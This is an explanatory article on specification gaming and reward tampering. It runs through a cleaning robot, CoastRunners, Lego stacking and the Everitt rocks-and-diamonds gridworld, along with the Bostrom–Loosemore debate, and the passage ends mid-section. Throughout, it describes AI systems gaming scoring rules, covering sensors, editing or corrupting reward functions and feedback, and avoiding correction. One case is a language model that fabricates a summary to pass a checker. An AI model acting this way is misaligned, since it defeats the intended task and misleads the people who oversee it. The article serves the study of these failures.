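# Literal goal satisfaction and reward hijacking as two routes to AI harm

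## Stated objectives, rewards and the two routes

Literal goal satisfaction and reward hijacking are two ways in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm while scoring well by the measure its designers chose. In literal goal satisfaction, the system achieves exactly the goal its designers gave it, but in a way nobody wanted. In reward hijacking, the system takes control of the process that scores its performance, so its score rises whether or not it does the task. Researchers often call both "reward hacking", and some regard reward hijacking as a special case of literal goal satisfaction.

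### A cleaning robot and its camera

The usual example is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident, including a broken vase and a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The example here is a simpler robot that works in a single room with a camera on the ceiling. A program counts the patches of dirt in each picture and sends the robot a score of minus one per patch. The robot receives −10 when there are ten patches on the floor and 0, the highest possible score, when there are none.

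The owner wants a clean room. This is the *intended task*, what the designers or users want done, whether or not they wrote it down. Much of it usually stays unwritten, for instance that the dirt should leave the room and that the vase should survive. The designers did write down a rule, "the less visible dirt in the room, the better". This is the *stated objective*, the goal or scoring rule that the AI is given. The *reward process* is everything that turns events in the room into the robot's reward: the camera, the counting program, any people whose judgements went into that program, and the wire that carries the result. The *observed reward* is the number this process produces, and it is the only reward the robot receives. It can differ from the reward that the robot's behaviour would earn under the intended task.

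Suppose the robot sweeps all the dirt into a cupboard, which the rule does not mention. The camera works, the program counts correctly, and no dirt is visible, so the robot receives 0. This is *literal satisfaction*, which means achieving the stated objective, with the reward process intact, in a way that defeats the intended task or other things people value. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, gives almost the same case. The designer's implicit goal is a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the explicit objective is to minimise visible clutter, so the robot may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

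Suppose instead that the robot hangs a cloth over the camera. The program counts no patches of dirt and the robot again receives 0, but anyone who walks in can see ten. This time the robot has not even achieved the stated objective. It has raised its observed reward by interfering with the reward process, which is called *reward hijacking*.

Nobody could tell these two cases apart, or tell either from real cleaning, by looking at the reward alone. Removing the cloth lowers the score of the robot that covered the camera to −10, while the robot that filled the cupboard still scores 0 because nothing was wrong with its camera. The distinction depends on how the objective is worded. If the rule had been "minimise the camera's count", covering the camera would literally satisfy it, and this is where disputes over classification begin.

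*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates something close to the cupboard case. The room is a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. The robot can move, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or lay a rug over a dirty cell. The scoring rule counts cells that are empty or covered, so covering dirt earns as much as vacuuming it. A separate tally, which the robot never receives, counts the dirt that reaches the bin.

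After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 without delivering any dirt. It had laid two rugs. The room starts at 20 points, so a third cell must also have stopped registering as dirty, presumably because the robot picked up the dirt and kept it, although Osei's later accounting credits the robot with a gain of only 2. The result shows that a standard learning method can find the shortcut without being instructed to conceal dirt, but not how common such behaviour is, because Osei deliberately built in the gap between score and task and trained the robot on one fixed layout.

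### Learning from reward, and goals in words

Osei's robot learned by *reinforcement learning*, a method of training by trial and error. At each step the AI, which the field calls an agent, takes an action, such as turning a wheel, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, along with a reward, which is a single number. Its *policy* is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what has happened so far to probabilities for the next action. Training adjusts the policy towards behaviour that brings more reward. The quantity to maximise, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set it out, is either the average reward or a discounted sum,

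r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, the value Osei used, a reward 40 steps away counts for about 13 per cent of one that arrives at once. If the cupboard is nearer than the bin, discounting alone favours the cupboard. Nothing in the procedure refers to the intended task.

A trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward. Training may stall, or the agent may explore too little to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward function the designers supplied and the one the agent's behaviour seems to follow.

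Agents also differ in how they find shortcuts. Osei's network estimates how much reward each action will bring, but it has no separate way to predict what the room will look like afterwards. Other agents plan with a *world model*, an internal model that predicts the effects of their actions. A *self-model* is the part of the world model that represents the AI itself, including the source of its reward.

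A goal written in words differs from a reward. "Keep the room clean" is about the room, and a person or system has to interpret it. A robot that acted on it as the owner meant it would gain nothing from covering the camera. A reward is a number that a physical device produces after the robot acts. A reward of −10 has the same effect on training whether it comes from ten patches of dirt or ten specks on the camera lens.

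Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, partly on reward. Users then give the models instructions in words, usually with no reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) test this later stage in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one of their set-ups, a model has to complete a series of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The prompt explains that a program will check, loosely, that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, the model found an article missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary of the article, which passes the check. "Stated objective" therefore has to cover written instructions as well as scoring rules, whereas observed reward exists only where a number reaches the AI.

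### Where the ideas come from

Stories about wishes granted too literally are much older than computers. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), names Midas and the genies of folklore as forerunners, and says the idea had been applied to AI by 1947, in the story *With Folded Hands*. The comparison with genies is only partly apt because, as one commenter on the summary pointed out, a fictional genie twists the request on purpose to prove a point about rash wishes, whereas the AI pursues only its goal and violates unstated wishes as a side effect.

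Reward hijacking has an early parallel in experiments on rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work for an electric current delivered to certain regions of their brains. The discovery was partly accidental, because James Olds was aiming at a different region and the electrode missed in one animal. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir of the psychologist, reprints his account of what followed. The experimenters kept food from a rat for 24 hours, then put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food. Given a lever that switched on the current, a rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more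 times and went to sleep. In later work, with electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus, the rate reached 2,000 presses an hour.

These experiments separated a reward signal from the things that normally trigger it, such as food. Critics objected that the current might simply be exciting a feeding centre, but in 1971 Olds and two co-workers used much finer electrodes and found sites that supported self-stimulation but not eating or drinking. The parallel with AI is looser than its popularity suggests, because the rats used electrodes and a lever that researchers had set up, while the robot with the cloth has to find its own way into the reward process. The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's 1969 science fiction, in which a man apparently starves to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain.

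Bostrom grouped the two ideas under the heading "malignant failure modes", meaning failures that involve human extinction, unlike the many in which an AI simply does not do much. A malignant failure presupposes a great deal of success, since only an extraordinarily competent system could cause one, and it leaves no chance to try again. One such mode is "perverse instantiation", in which the AI does what people ask, but in a destructive way they did not foresee, because that is the easiest way to do it. His example is a request to make people smile. He included wireheading in this category because an AI whose goal is to maximise a reward signal can meet that goal by manipulating the signal directly.

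Amodei and colleagues also treated the two routes together, but described the physical basis of hijacking more concretely. They observed that even a reward as abstract as a board game score has to exist somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it.

Leike and colleagues made the distinction that most later work follows. They used "reward hacking" for any exploitation of loopholes in the process that determines reward, and divided it into two types, with names taken from earlier papers. In *reward gaming*, the reward function mistakenly gives high reward to some undesired behaviour, and the agent exploits the mistake. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, bypassing or changing the reward function. They listed four parts of that process that an agent could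 interfere with, and each has a counterpart in the robot's room.

| Part of the reward process | Name of the interference | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward function sees | Input tampering | Hangs a cloth over the camera |
| The rule or program that computes reward | Reward function tampering | Edits the counting program so that every picture yields zero |
| The people or data that teach the reward function | Feedback tampering | Gets the person who labels the training pictures to mark dirty floors as clean |
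| The signal that carries the result | Wireheading | Writes 1,000,000 into the memory cell that holds the reward |

The cloth can never earn more than 0, the score of a spotless room. Writing to the memory cell has no such ceiling.

Leike and colleagues made this division because the two problems might need different solutions. Better reward functions can in principle fix reward gaming, though they called it an open question whether this would work in practice. Tampering might instead require stronger protection for the software, the hardware and the feedback. In the robot's case, adding "including inside cupboards" to the rule, with some way of checking the cupboards, deals with the hidden dirt but not the cloth. Their one worked example of tampering was the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program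 itself a higher score. In 2018 they thought such examples somewhat contrived, and left open whether careful software design would be enough to prevent them.

### Usage

The terminology is still unsettled. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" to describe a robot that disables its own vision, one that covers messes with something it cannot see through, and one that hides from people who might point out new messes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses the term broadly, to cover both reward tampering and "specification gaming", a common name for literal satisfaction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it more narrowly as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, which fits the cupboard example better than the cloth example. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment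 via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first treats specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then a few lines later lists it as one of reward hacking's six categories, alongside reward tampering and wireheading.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point to a further ambiguity, since some authors use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training has ended. Their own definition of specification gaming covers any unintended action that scores highly, so it would also include the cloth over the camera.

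"Wireheading" also varies in meaning. Amodei and colleagues apply it to tampering with the physical implementation of reward, including the sensor that counts a game's score, but they discuss the robot that closes its eyes under a different heading. Many other authors use it for reward hijacking in general.

From here on, "reward hacking" means getting unintended reward by any means, including both routes. "Reward hijacking" means what most of the research literature calls reward tampering, and "wireheading" means only setting the reward signal directly. When an author writes only "reward hacking", the reader has to check what the system did to tell which route is meant.

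## How achieving a stated objective causes harm

The robot that swept dirt into a cupboard exploited a gap in its rule, which counted only visible dirt. Nearly every written goal has such gaps, but people seldom notice them because other people fill them in sensibly. An AI that simply searches for the highest score doesn't fill them in. It will sacrifice something the objective omits if that raises its score, and an AI that searches better will usually sacrifice more.

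### The omitted variable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known statement of the problem in 2014, in a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) on the website Edge. He considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reprints the passage.

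A made-up example shows why the extremes appear. An AI splits ten units of a resource between x and y. People value the result at √(xy), so they want some of each, but the designers tell the AI to maximise x.

| x (the AI's score) | y | Value to people, √(xy) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI starts at (2,8), score and value rise together until x reaches 5, and anyone watching would conclude that the objective works. Beyond that point, the score keeps rising but value to people falls. Moving x from 5 to 8 lowers value by one unit, and moving it from 9.9 to 10 lowers value by about as much again. An AI too weak to get past 8 would do modest harm, while a perfect optimiser would reduce value to zero. The AI reduces y only to get more x, so it can cause this harm without any hostility to y.

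The outcome in this example depends on two features. First, x and y compete. An AI that drew x from a separate supply could maximise it without reducing y. Second, the example uses a square root. If people valued the plain sum x + y, every split would be worth ten to them and the AI could do no harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, holds that human values are much more like the square root than the sum. He illustrates this claim, but does not prove it, with two comparisons. One, quoted by John Danaher in an essay for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), is that dialling nine of a telephone number's ten digits correctly does not reach somebody 90 per cent similar. The other is an alien species that shares almost all human values but hardly ever gets bored, and so might use most of its computing power to replay a single peak experience.

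Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out general conditions under which achieving a stated objective causes harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the robot's objective covers only J of them. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

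A floor may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state need not be bad. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it must be. The condition is that, for any given amount of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much to the person is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while gains in other attributes keep the total value up. When the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push value down to any chosen level. The sum x + y fails the condition because a huge surplus of x can offset an equally huge deficit in y.

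They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to no more than 100, so the best total is 20, with each at 5. A system that pursues only revenue and engagement quality drives both to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The total rises at first, because the system starts from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being to spare, then levels off and drops. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. These results assume a robot that optimises one fixed objective for ever. They show the direction in which an incomplete objective pushes, but not how far any real recommendation system has gone.

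Russell's statement also seems to assume that the AI is maximising something. A post called *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the statement holds when variables need only reach ordinary, plausible values. An AI told to bring x to 5 could stop at (5,5) without harming anyone. Bostrom doubted that modest targets are so safe. As Danaher recounts the argument, an AI told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more, or builds a vast computer to look for ways it might have miscounted. In effect it is now maximising certainty. The argument works against an AI that values any increase in probability, however small, but designers could ask for 95 per cent confidence instead. Bostrom replied that the AI might still choose some strange way of becoming 95 per cent sure. That is only a possibility,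 and Danaher admitted that he did not know what to make of it.

An objective can cause trouble even when nothing is missing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward is correct except that it also gives a little for a useful intermediate step. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Staying at the intermediate step gives M/20 per time step. Suppose M is 100 and the wait is 1,000 time steps (figures chosen here for illustration). An agent that keeps going for the goal averages about 0.1 per time step, and one that never leaves the intermediate step averages 5, so the reward-maximising policy is to stay there.

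### A boat and a block

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in an agent that the company's researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

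The score counted targets correctly throughout, and nothing interfered with it. In the ten-unit example, targets are x, progress round the course is y, and both use the boat's time, all of which the agent spent on targets.

In the second historical case, from 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm instead turned the red block upside down, which left its bottom face on top. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes the case, points out that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

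The block-stacking example does not quite fit the account of extremes. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red one raises its bottom face as high as stacking it does, so the reward did not favour flipping, which was just easier. An omitted requirement can therefore go unmet because meeting it takes effort and adds no reward, even without competition for resources.

The main lesson Krakovna and colleagues draw is that errors in an objective matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may never discover an intricate shortcut, so it does something closer to what the designer intended, whereas a stronger one finds the shortcut. The same small error can therefore go from harmless to serious without anyone changing the objective.

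Search of this kind also produces strange solutions that people admire, so a solution's strangeness doesn't show whether it is good. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, retells the case of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to play a move called a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players now study it. AlphaGo broke an unwritten convention, as the boat did, but its objective was to win, which was what its designers wanted, so the objective left out nothing they cared about.

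In a less welcome case from the same collection, AI systems sought out drug-induced hallucinations within a video game and so falsely appeared to succeed. If the scoring rule relied on what the game character perceived, this satisfied the rule literally, though one could also count the character's senses as part of the reward process and call it hijacking. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes for interest, so the collection cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. But they largely excluded tests that researchers had staged to bring out bad behaviour, and most of their cases surprised people who were working on something else. This makes the cases better evidence than staged tests that shortcuts arise even when nobody is trying to elicit them.

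### "Make us smile"

Bostrom illustrates *perverse instantiation* with the apparently kind goal of making people smile. Programmers give this goal to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, and imagine that it will tell jokes. The AI compares ways of producing smiles and finds that jokes are laborious and unreliable, whereas paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a beaming grin works every time.

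If the programmers foresaw this, they might amend the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. They might give up on smiles and ask it to make people happy, and it then implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each amendment rules out one solution, and the AI finds the next easiest one that is still permitted. According to Danaher, programmers keep missing these solutions because people have innate and learned filters that stop them from considering paralysis as a way to cheer someone up. An AI may not have these filters.

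The article *Edge instantiation* argues that the problem is more systematic than the ambiguity of a word like "smile", which covers both a happy face and a paralysed one. An AI that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles would sometimes surprise people, but one that maximises the number of smiles favours the smallest possible ones, because they leave room for more, and these are very unlike anything the programmers had in mind. This is another example of Russell's omitted variable, since nobody constrained the size of each smile.

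The example assumes an AI with almost unlimited power over human bodies, and nobody has observed anything like that. Though vivid, it supports only the narrower point that people cannot make a bad objective safe just by listing the outcomes they have thought of.

### Where the wrong goal comes from

People can end up with paralysed faces, or with ten units of x and none of y, for different reasons. The simplest is that the designers wrote the objective badly, as they did for the boat and the block. The AI's understanding of human wishes hardly matters in these cases, because the boat agent satisfied its objective with no concept of a race.

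The designers may instead write no objective and leave the AI to work out what people want from their choices, examples or ratings. The AI may then infer the wrong goal and satisfy it. Suppose that, before the AI splits the ten units, it watches people choose between options in which y is always 5. They take whichever option has more x. The AI concludes that x is what people want and, once in charge of the split, gives them ten units of it. It could not learn from their choices that they also value y, because y never varied. OpenAI described a similar danger when discussing possible remedies for the boat. An agent that learned its goals from many racing games, where driving off the road carries a small penalty, might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a setting where the stakes are much higher.

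In the remaining variant, the AI knows exactly what people meant, but its designers did not build it to pursue that. Bostrom's superintelligence may be well aware that the programmers had jokes in mind, but its goal is smiles, and it cares about their intentions only as a means to that goal. Knowing those intentions might help it behave as the programmers hoped until they could no longer switch it off or change its goal. Danaher objects that this suggestion has significant epistemic drawbacks, one of which is presumably that good behaviour would no longer be evidence of good goals.

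These variants differ in how the AI would respond to being told about the mistake. An AI that misunderstood what people want should change course, because the message corrects its misunderstanding. An AI that already knew what people want would learn nothing new, and the boat agent could not process the message at all, because it responds only to its score.

### Could a clever AI be so literal?

Many people find it hard to believe that an AI could know what its designers meant and still not act on it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling human faces. He suggested that, given enough power, it might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, because the network would count those as smiles too. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in 2006 that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent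 to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Richard Loosemore develops this reply in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argues against the scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure decides to force everyone onto a dopamine drip. An AI that capable, he says, must know that its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to break off a search early. If its programmers tell it that the drip is plainly the result of a design error and it goes ahead anyway, it is treating its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". That assumption contradicts what the AI knows about its own fallibility. Loosemore argues that an AI able to tolerate such a contradiction would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, and so would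 never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Loosemore stresses that none of this relies on the AI sharing human morals, since he accuses it only of being illogical.

An early commenter on Loosemore's essay gave the standard reply. Suppose the programmers' code tells the AI to maximise a quantity labelled B001, which they believe captures benevolence. The AI may realise that B001 is not what people mean by benevolence, and that the programmers would have preferred another quantity, B002. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the position his essay set out to refute.

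Russell made the same reply to another sceptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had claimed that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell accepts that the machine may fully understand the problems its plan causes for people. But they concern things that people left out of its goal, so the machine has no reason to avoid them. He compares it to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

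Much of the dispute is about what counts as an "error". Suppose an AI has moved all ten units to x and correctly predicts that people will value the result at zero and protest. None of its beliefs is false. The designers made an error when they told it to maximise x, but that is not a flaw in the AI's reasoning, so even an AI that doubts its own conclusions as much as Loosemore wants would find nothing to correct. The contradiction he describes therefore does not arise for an AI whose goal really is to maximise x.

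If an AI is trying to give people what they want but is wrong about what that is, their protests are strong evidence of its mistake. Ignoring them would be a failure of reasoning, and an AI that reasoned this badly would probably fail elsewhere too. Loosemore and Hibbard's objection is therefore persuasive against stories in which a superintelligence simply misunderstands its instructions.

Loosemore is also right that literal-mindedness is a feature of particular designs. He proposes "checking code" that would compare the AI's plans with what its programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had thought such a check an extremely good idea, but added that an AI might satisfy it best by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why the AI would do that before checking whether it was acceptable. The two seem to have different mechanisms in mind. Yudkowsky's example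 is a preference for maximising the programmers' satisfaction, which gives the AI one more quantity to increase. Loosemore's is a test that every plan must pass, including any plan to rewire the programmers.

Loosemore's claim that a better kind of mind would solve the problem is harder to defend. He favours systems that decide by balancing many weak constraints at once, and he cites the roughly seven billion people then alive as working examples. But people often understand what someone else wants without wanting it themselves.

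The reply to Loosemore shows only that great intelligence and an absurd goal can go together, not that they are likely to. Whether they do depends on how people build the system. The two sides are closer on how to build it than their tone suggests. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell recommends machines that are uncertain about their true objective, and such a machine would treat a protest as evidence about what that objective is.

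### What language models change

Bostrom, Loosemore and their critics were discussing an AI whose goal somebody would have to write in code. Language models learn from human text and take instructions in ordinary words, which strengthens the sceptics' case. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that no perverse reading was possible, because an AI that could not understand the second half of the instruction would not understand "make ten paperclips" either. This argument is doubtful for coded goals, since paperclips may be far easier to define in code than a disturbance to the world. It is much stronger for a language model, which interprets both halves with the same network and was trained on many examples of how people use such phrases. For example, someone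 who asks a chatbot for help in making a friend smile gets jokes and gift ideas.

But reward also shapes the models' skills in mathematics and coding, as Dharna and colleagues describe, and the scoring rule behind it may again leave something out. They conclude from case studies that these models have not resolved the old failures and can make them worse. They mention language models that manipulated labelling systems to maximise their apparent performance. The model that made up a summary of a missing article, in the experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, is similar evidence, because it could hardly have written a plausible summary without knowing what a summary is for.

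Language models make it less plausible that an AI would misread a wish, and more relevant that it might understand the wish and do something else. Sceptics also have a new argument, because a model trained on human text learns what people mean and also tends to act on requests as the speaker intended. Experiments are needed to find out how well that tendency survives further training for a high score. The failures described here are small, and a faked summary is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do with a goal like "make us smile".

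## How an AI can take control of its reward

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers could close every gap in its rule, so that only a floor the owner would call clean earned the top score. The rule would still have to run on a real computer and get its information from a real camera. Researchers at DeepMind made the same point about reward functions in general, arguing that even if one captured the task perfectly, designers would still have to make sure that the agent does not tamper with it.

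### From the floor to the number

The cleaning robot can interfere with its reward process at four places, including the people who train the program. The table shows how ten patches of dirt pass through the process in each case.

| Interference | Patches on the floor | Patches in the picture | Program's output | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Inputs: a cloth over the camera | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
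| Reward function: an edited program | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Human feedback: false labels, then retraining | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal: a number written to the memory cell | 10 | 10 | −10 | 1,000,000 |

The owner cares about the first column of figures, which never changes. The rows for the edited program and the false labels are identical, so nobody could use the figures to tell these two cases apart. An investigator would have to find out whether the robot changed the code or people retrained the program on labels the robot had corrupted.

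Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give examples from other systems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example of tampering with inputs, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to design one itself. Its update replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues classify this as feedback tampering because people use updates to correct the reward function, but it also changes the reward function itself.

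As an example of tampering with human feedback, the paper gives Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If this is true, and the intended task is to show people useful content, then present-day systems already tamper with their reward process. As an example of tampering with the reward signal, the paper cites rats that pressed a lever for an electric current to the brain, and adds that people with electrodes in their brains to treat mental illness have shown similar effects. The car and the forged update are imaginary examples, and the social media example is a conjecture.

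Everitt and colleagues divide these kinds of interference into two problems. They call interference with inputs "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. "RF tampering" covers the other three places, which involve the reward function, its training or its output.

### When influence becomes tampering

An agent can hardly avoid influencing its reward process. A robot with a camera on its head changes the camera's image whenever it turns, and an assistant that asks its user a question affects the feedback it gets. Everitt and colleagues therefore need definitions that exclude ordinary influence.

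Designers expect the reward function they built to match the one they intended, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. They often leave these conditions unstated, but typically the agent must not edit the code or corrupt the feedback. Under one definition, an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

An agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function if it pushes the relationship between those inputs and the things that matter for the task outside the range the designers intended. Designers expect some variation in this relationship, such as when a robot turns its head.

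The phrase "things that matter for the task" is essential. A camera with a cloth over it still works in the sense that it shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on the dirt, which is what matters for the task.

Under these definitions, the same physical act can be tampering in one system and normal operation in another. A robot that moves its camera is tampering if its designers assumed the camera would stay fixed, but not if they designed it to move. An outsider would therefore need to know the designers' assumptions, as well as the physical facts, to tell whether the robot had tampered.

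### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues demonstrate reward function tampering in a small grid world. The agent moves one cell at a time and can push one diamond and two rocks. The designers want the diamond, but not the rocks, in a goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

The agent receives a different reward. Two cells of the grid hold numbers, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, each of which is either −1 or +1. The observed reward at each time step is

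Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

These two cells stand in for the program that would compute reward in a real system. When the agent steps on one of them, the number there changes sign. Another cell represents the user, and visiting it sets both numbers to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both numbers start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains a point for a rock and loses one for a diamond. The designers are relying on the agent to visit the user and not to flip the numbers itself.

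The same idea can be written for any task. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, which in the grid includes the positions of the objects. Let Θₜ be the settings of the *implemented* reward function, the one actually running at time t, and let Θ∗ be the settings of the *intended* one. Then

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ∗)

Standard reinforcement learning theory uses a single reward function and assumes that maximising it means doing the task. In this model, by contrast, the reward function's settings, Θₜ, can change at every step. The probability of each change depends on the current settings, the intended settings, the state and the agent's action. The intended settings matter because the user's corrections reflect them, and the action matters because the agent can interfere.

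The agent can collect objects in at least three ways. The figures below follow from the rules and show the reward per time step once the objects are in place.

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | What it collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user and flips nothing | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
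| Walks around the user and flips Θ_diamond | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, does best by getting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. It then receives 1 + 2 = 3 at each step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Over 50 steps, the observed reward totals 150 and the intended reward totals −50. The agent needs to flip only Θ_diamond, because rocks already earn a point. If it flipped both numbers, it would install the reward function the designers wanted.

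An agent that walks around the user to avoid correction is also tampering, even if it flips nothing, because it keeps a faulty reward function in place. Its result is the worst in the table by the intended measure, since the agent that flips Θ_diamond does deliver the diamond. The agent that gains the most from tampering therefore doesn't always do the most harm.

Visiting the user does not solve the problem either, because after the user's correction the agent can walk to Θ_rock, flip it back to +1, and again earn 3 per step. The correction lasts only as long as the agent stays off those cells.

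These results describe a perfect reward maximiser, which may not resemble an agent that learns by trial and error. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with trained agents in an earlier version of the grid. Its rules came from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words. The reward was correct at the start, but there were more rocks than diamonds, so the agent could earn the most by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. It earned more reward than a redesigned agent that did not tamper, but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

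The version in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, also starts with the correct reward. Its main level has one diamond, three rocks, four goal cells and no user. An agent that doesn't tamper with the reward earns 1 per step for the diamond. An agent that flips the rock switch and fills the goal area earns 4, while the intended reward falls to 1 − 3 = −2. The program records the intended reward separately and hides it from the agent.

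In both versions the agent gains by tampering even though the designers made no mistake in the reward function. In the boat race, by contrast, a better scoring rule would have removed the reason to circle the lagoon. However, the grids make tampering very easy, because the switches lie on the floor a few steps from the rocks and an agent that wanders about will step on them by accident. The experiment shows that a standard agent will learn to tamper when it can stumble on a way to do so, but it provides no evidence about how hard such a way would be to find in a real system.

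### Tracing the paths to reward

Everitt and colleagues explain the agent's behaviour with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it is maximising, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

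In the grid, the agent's first action, A₁, can affect the next reward, R₂, by two routes:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

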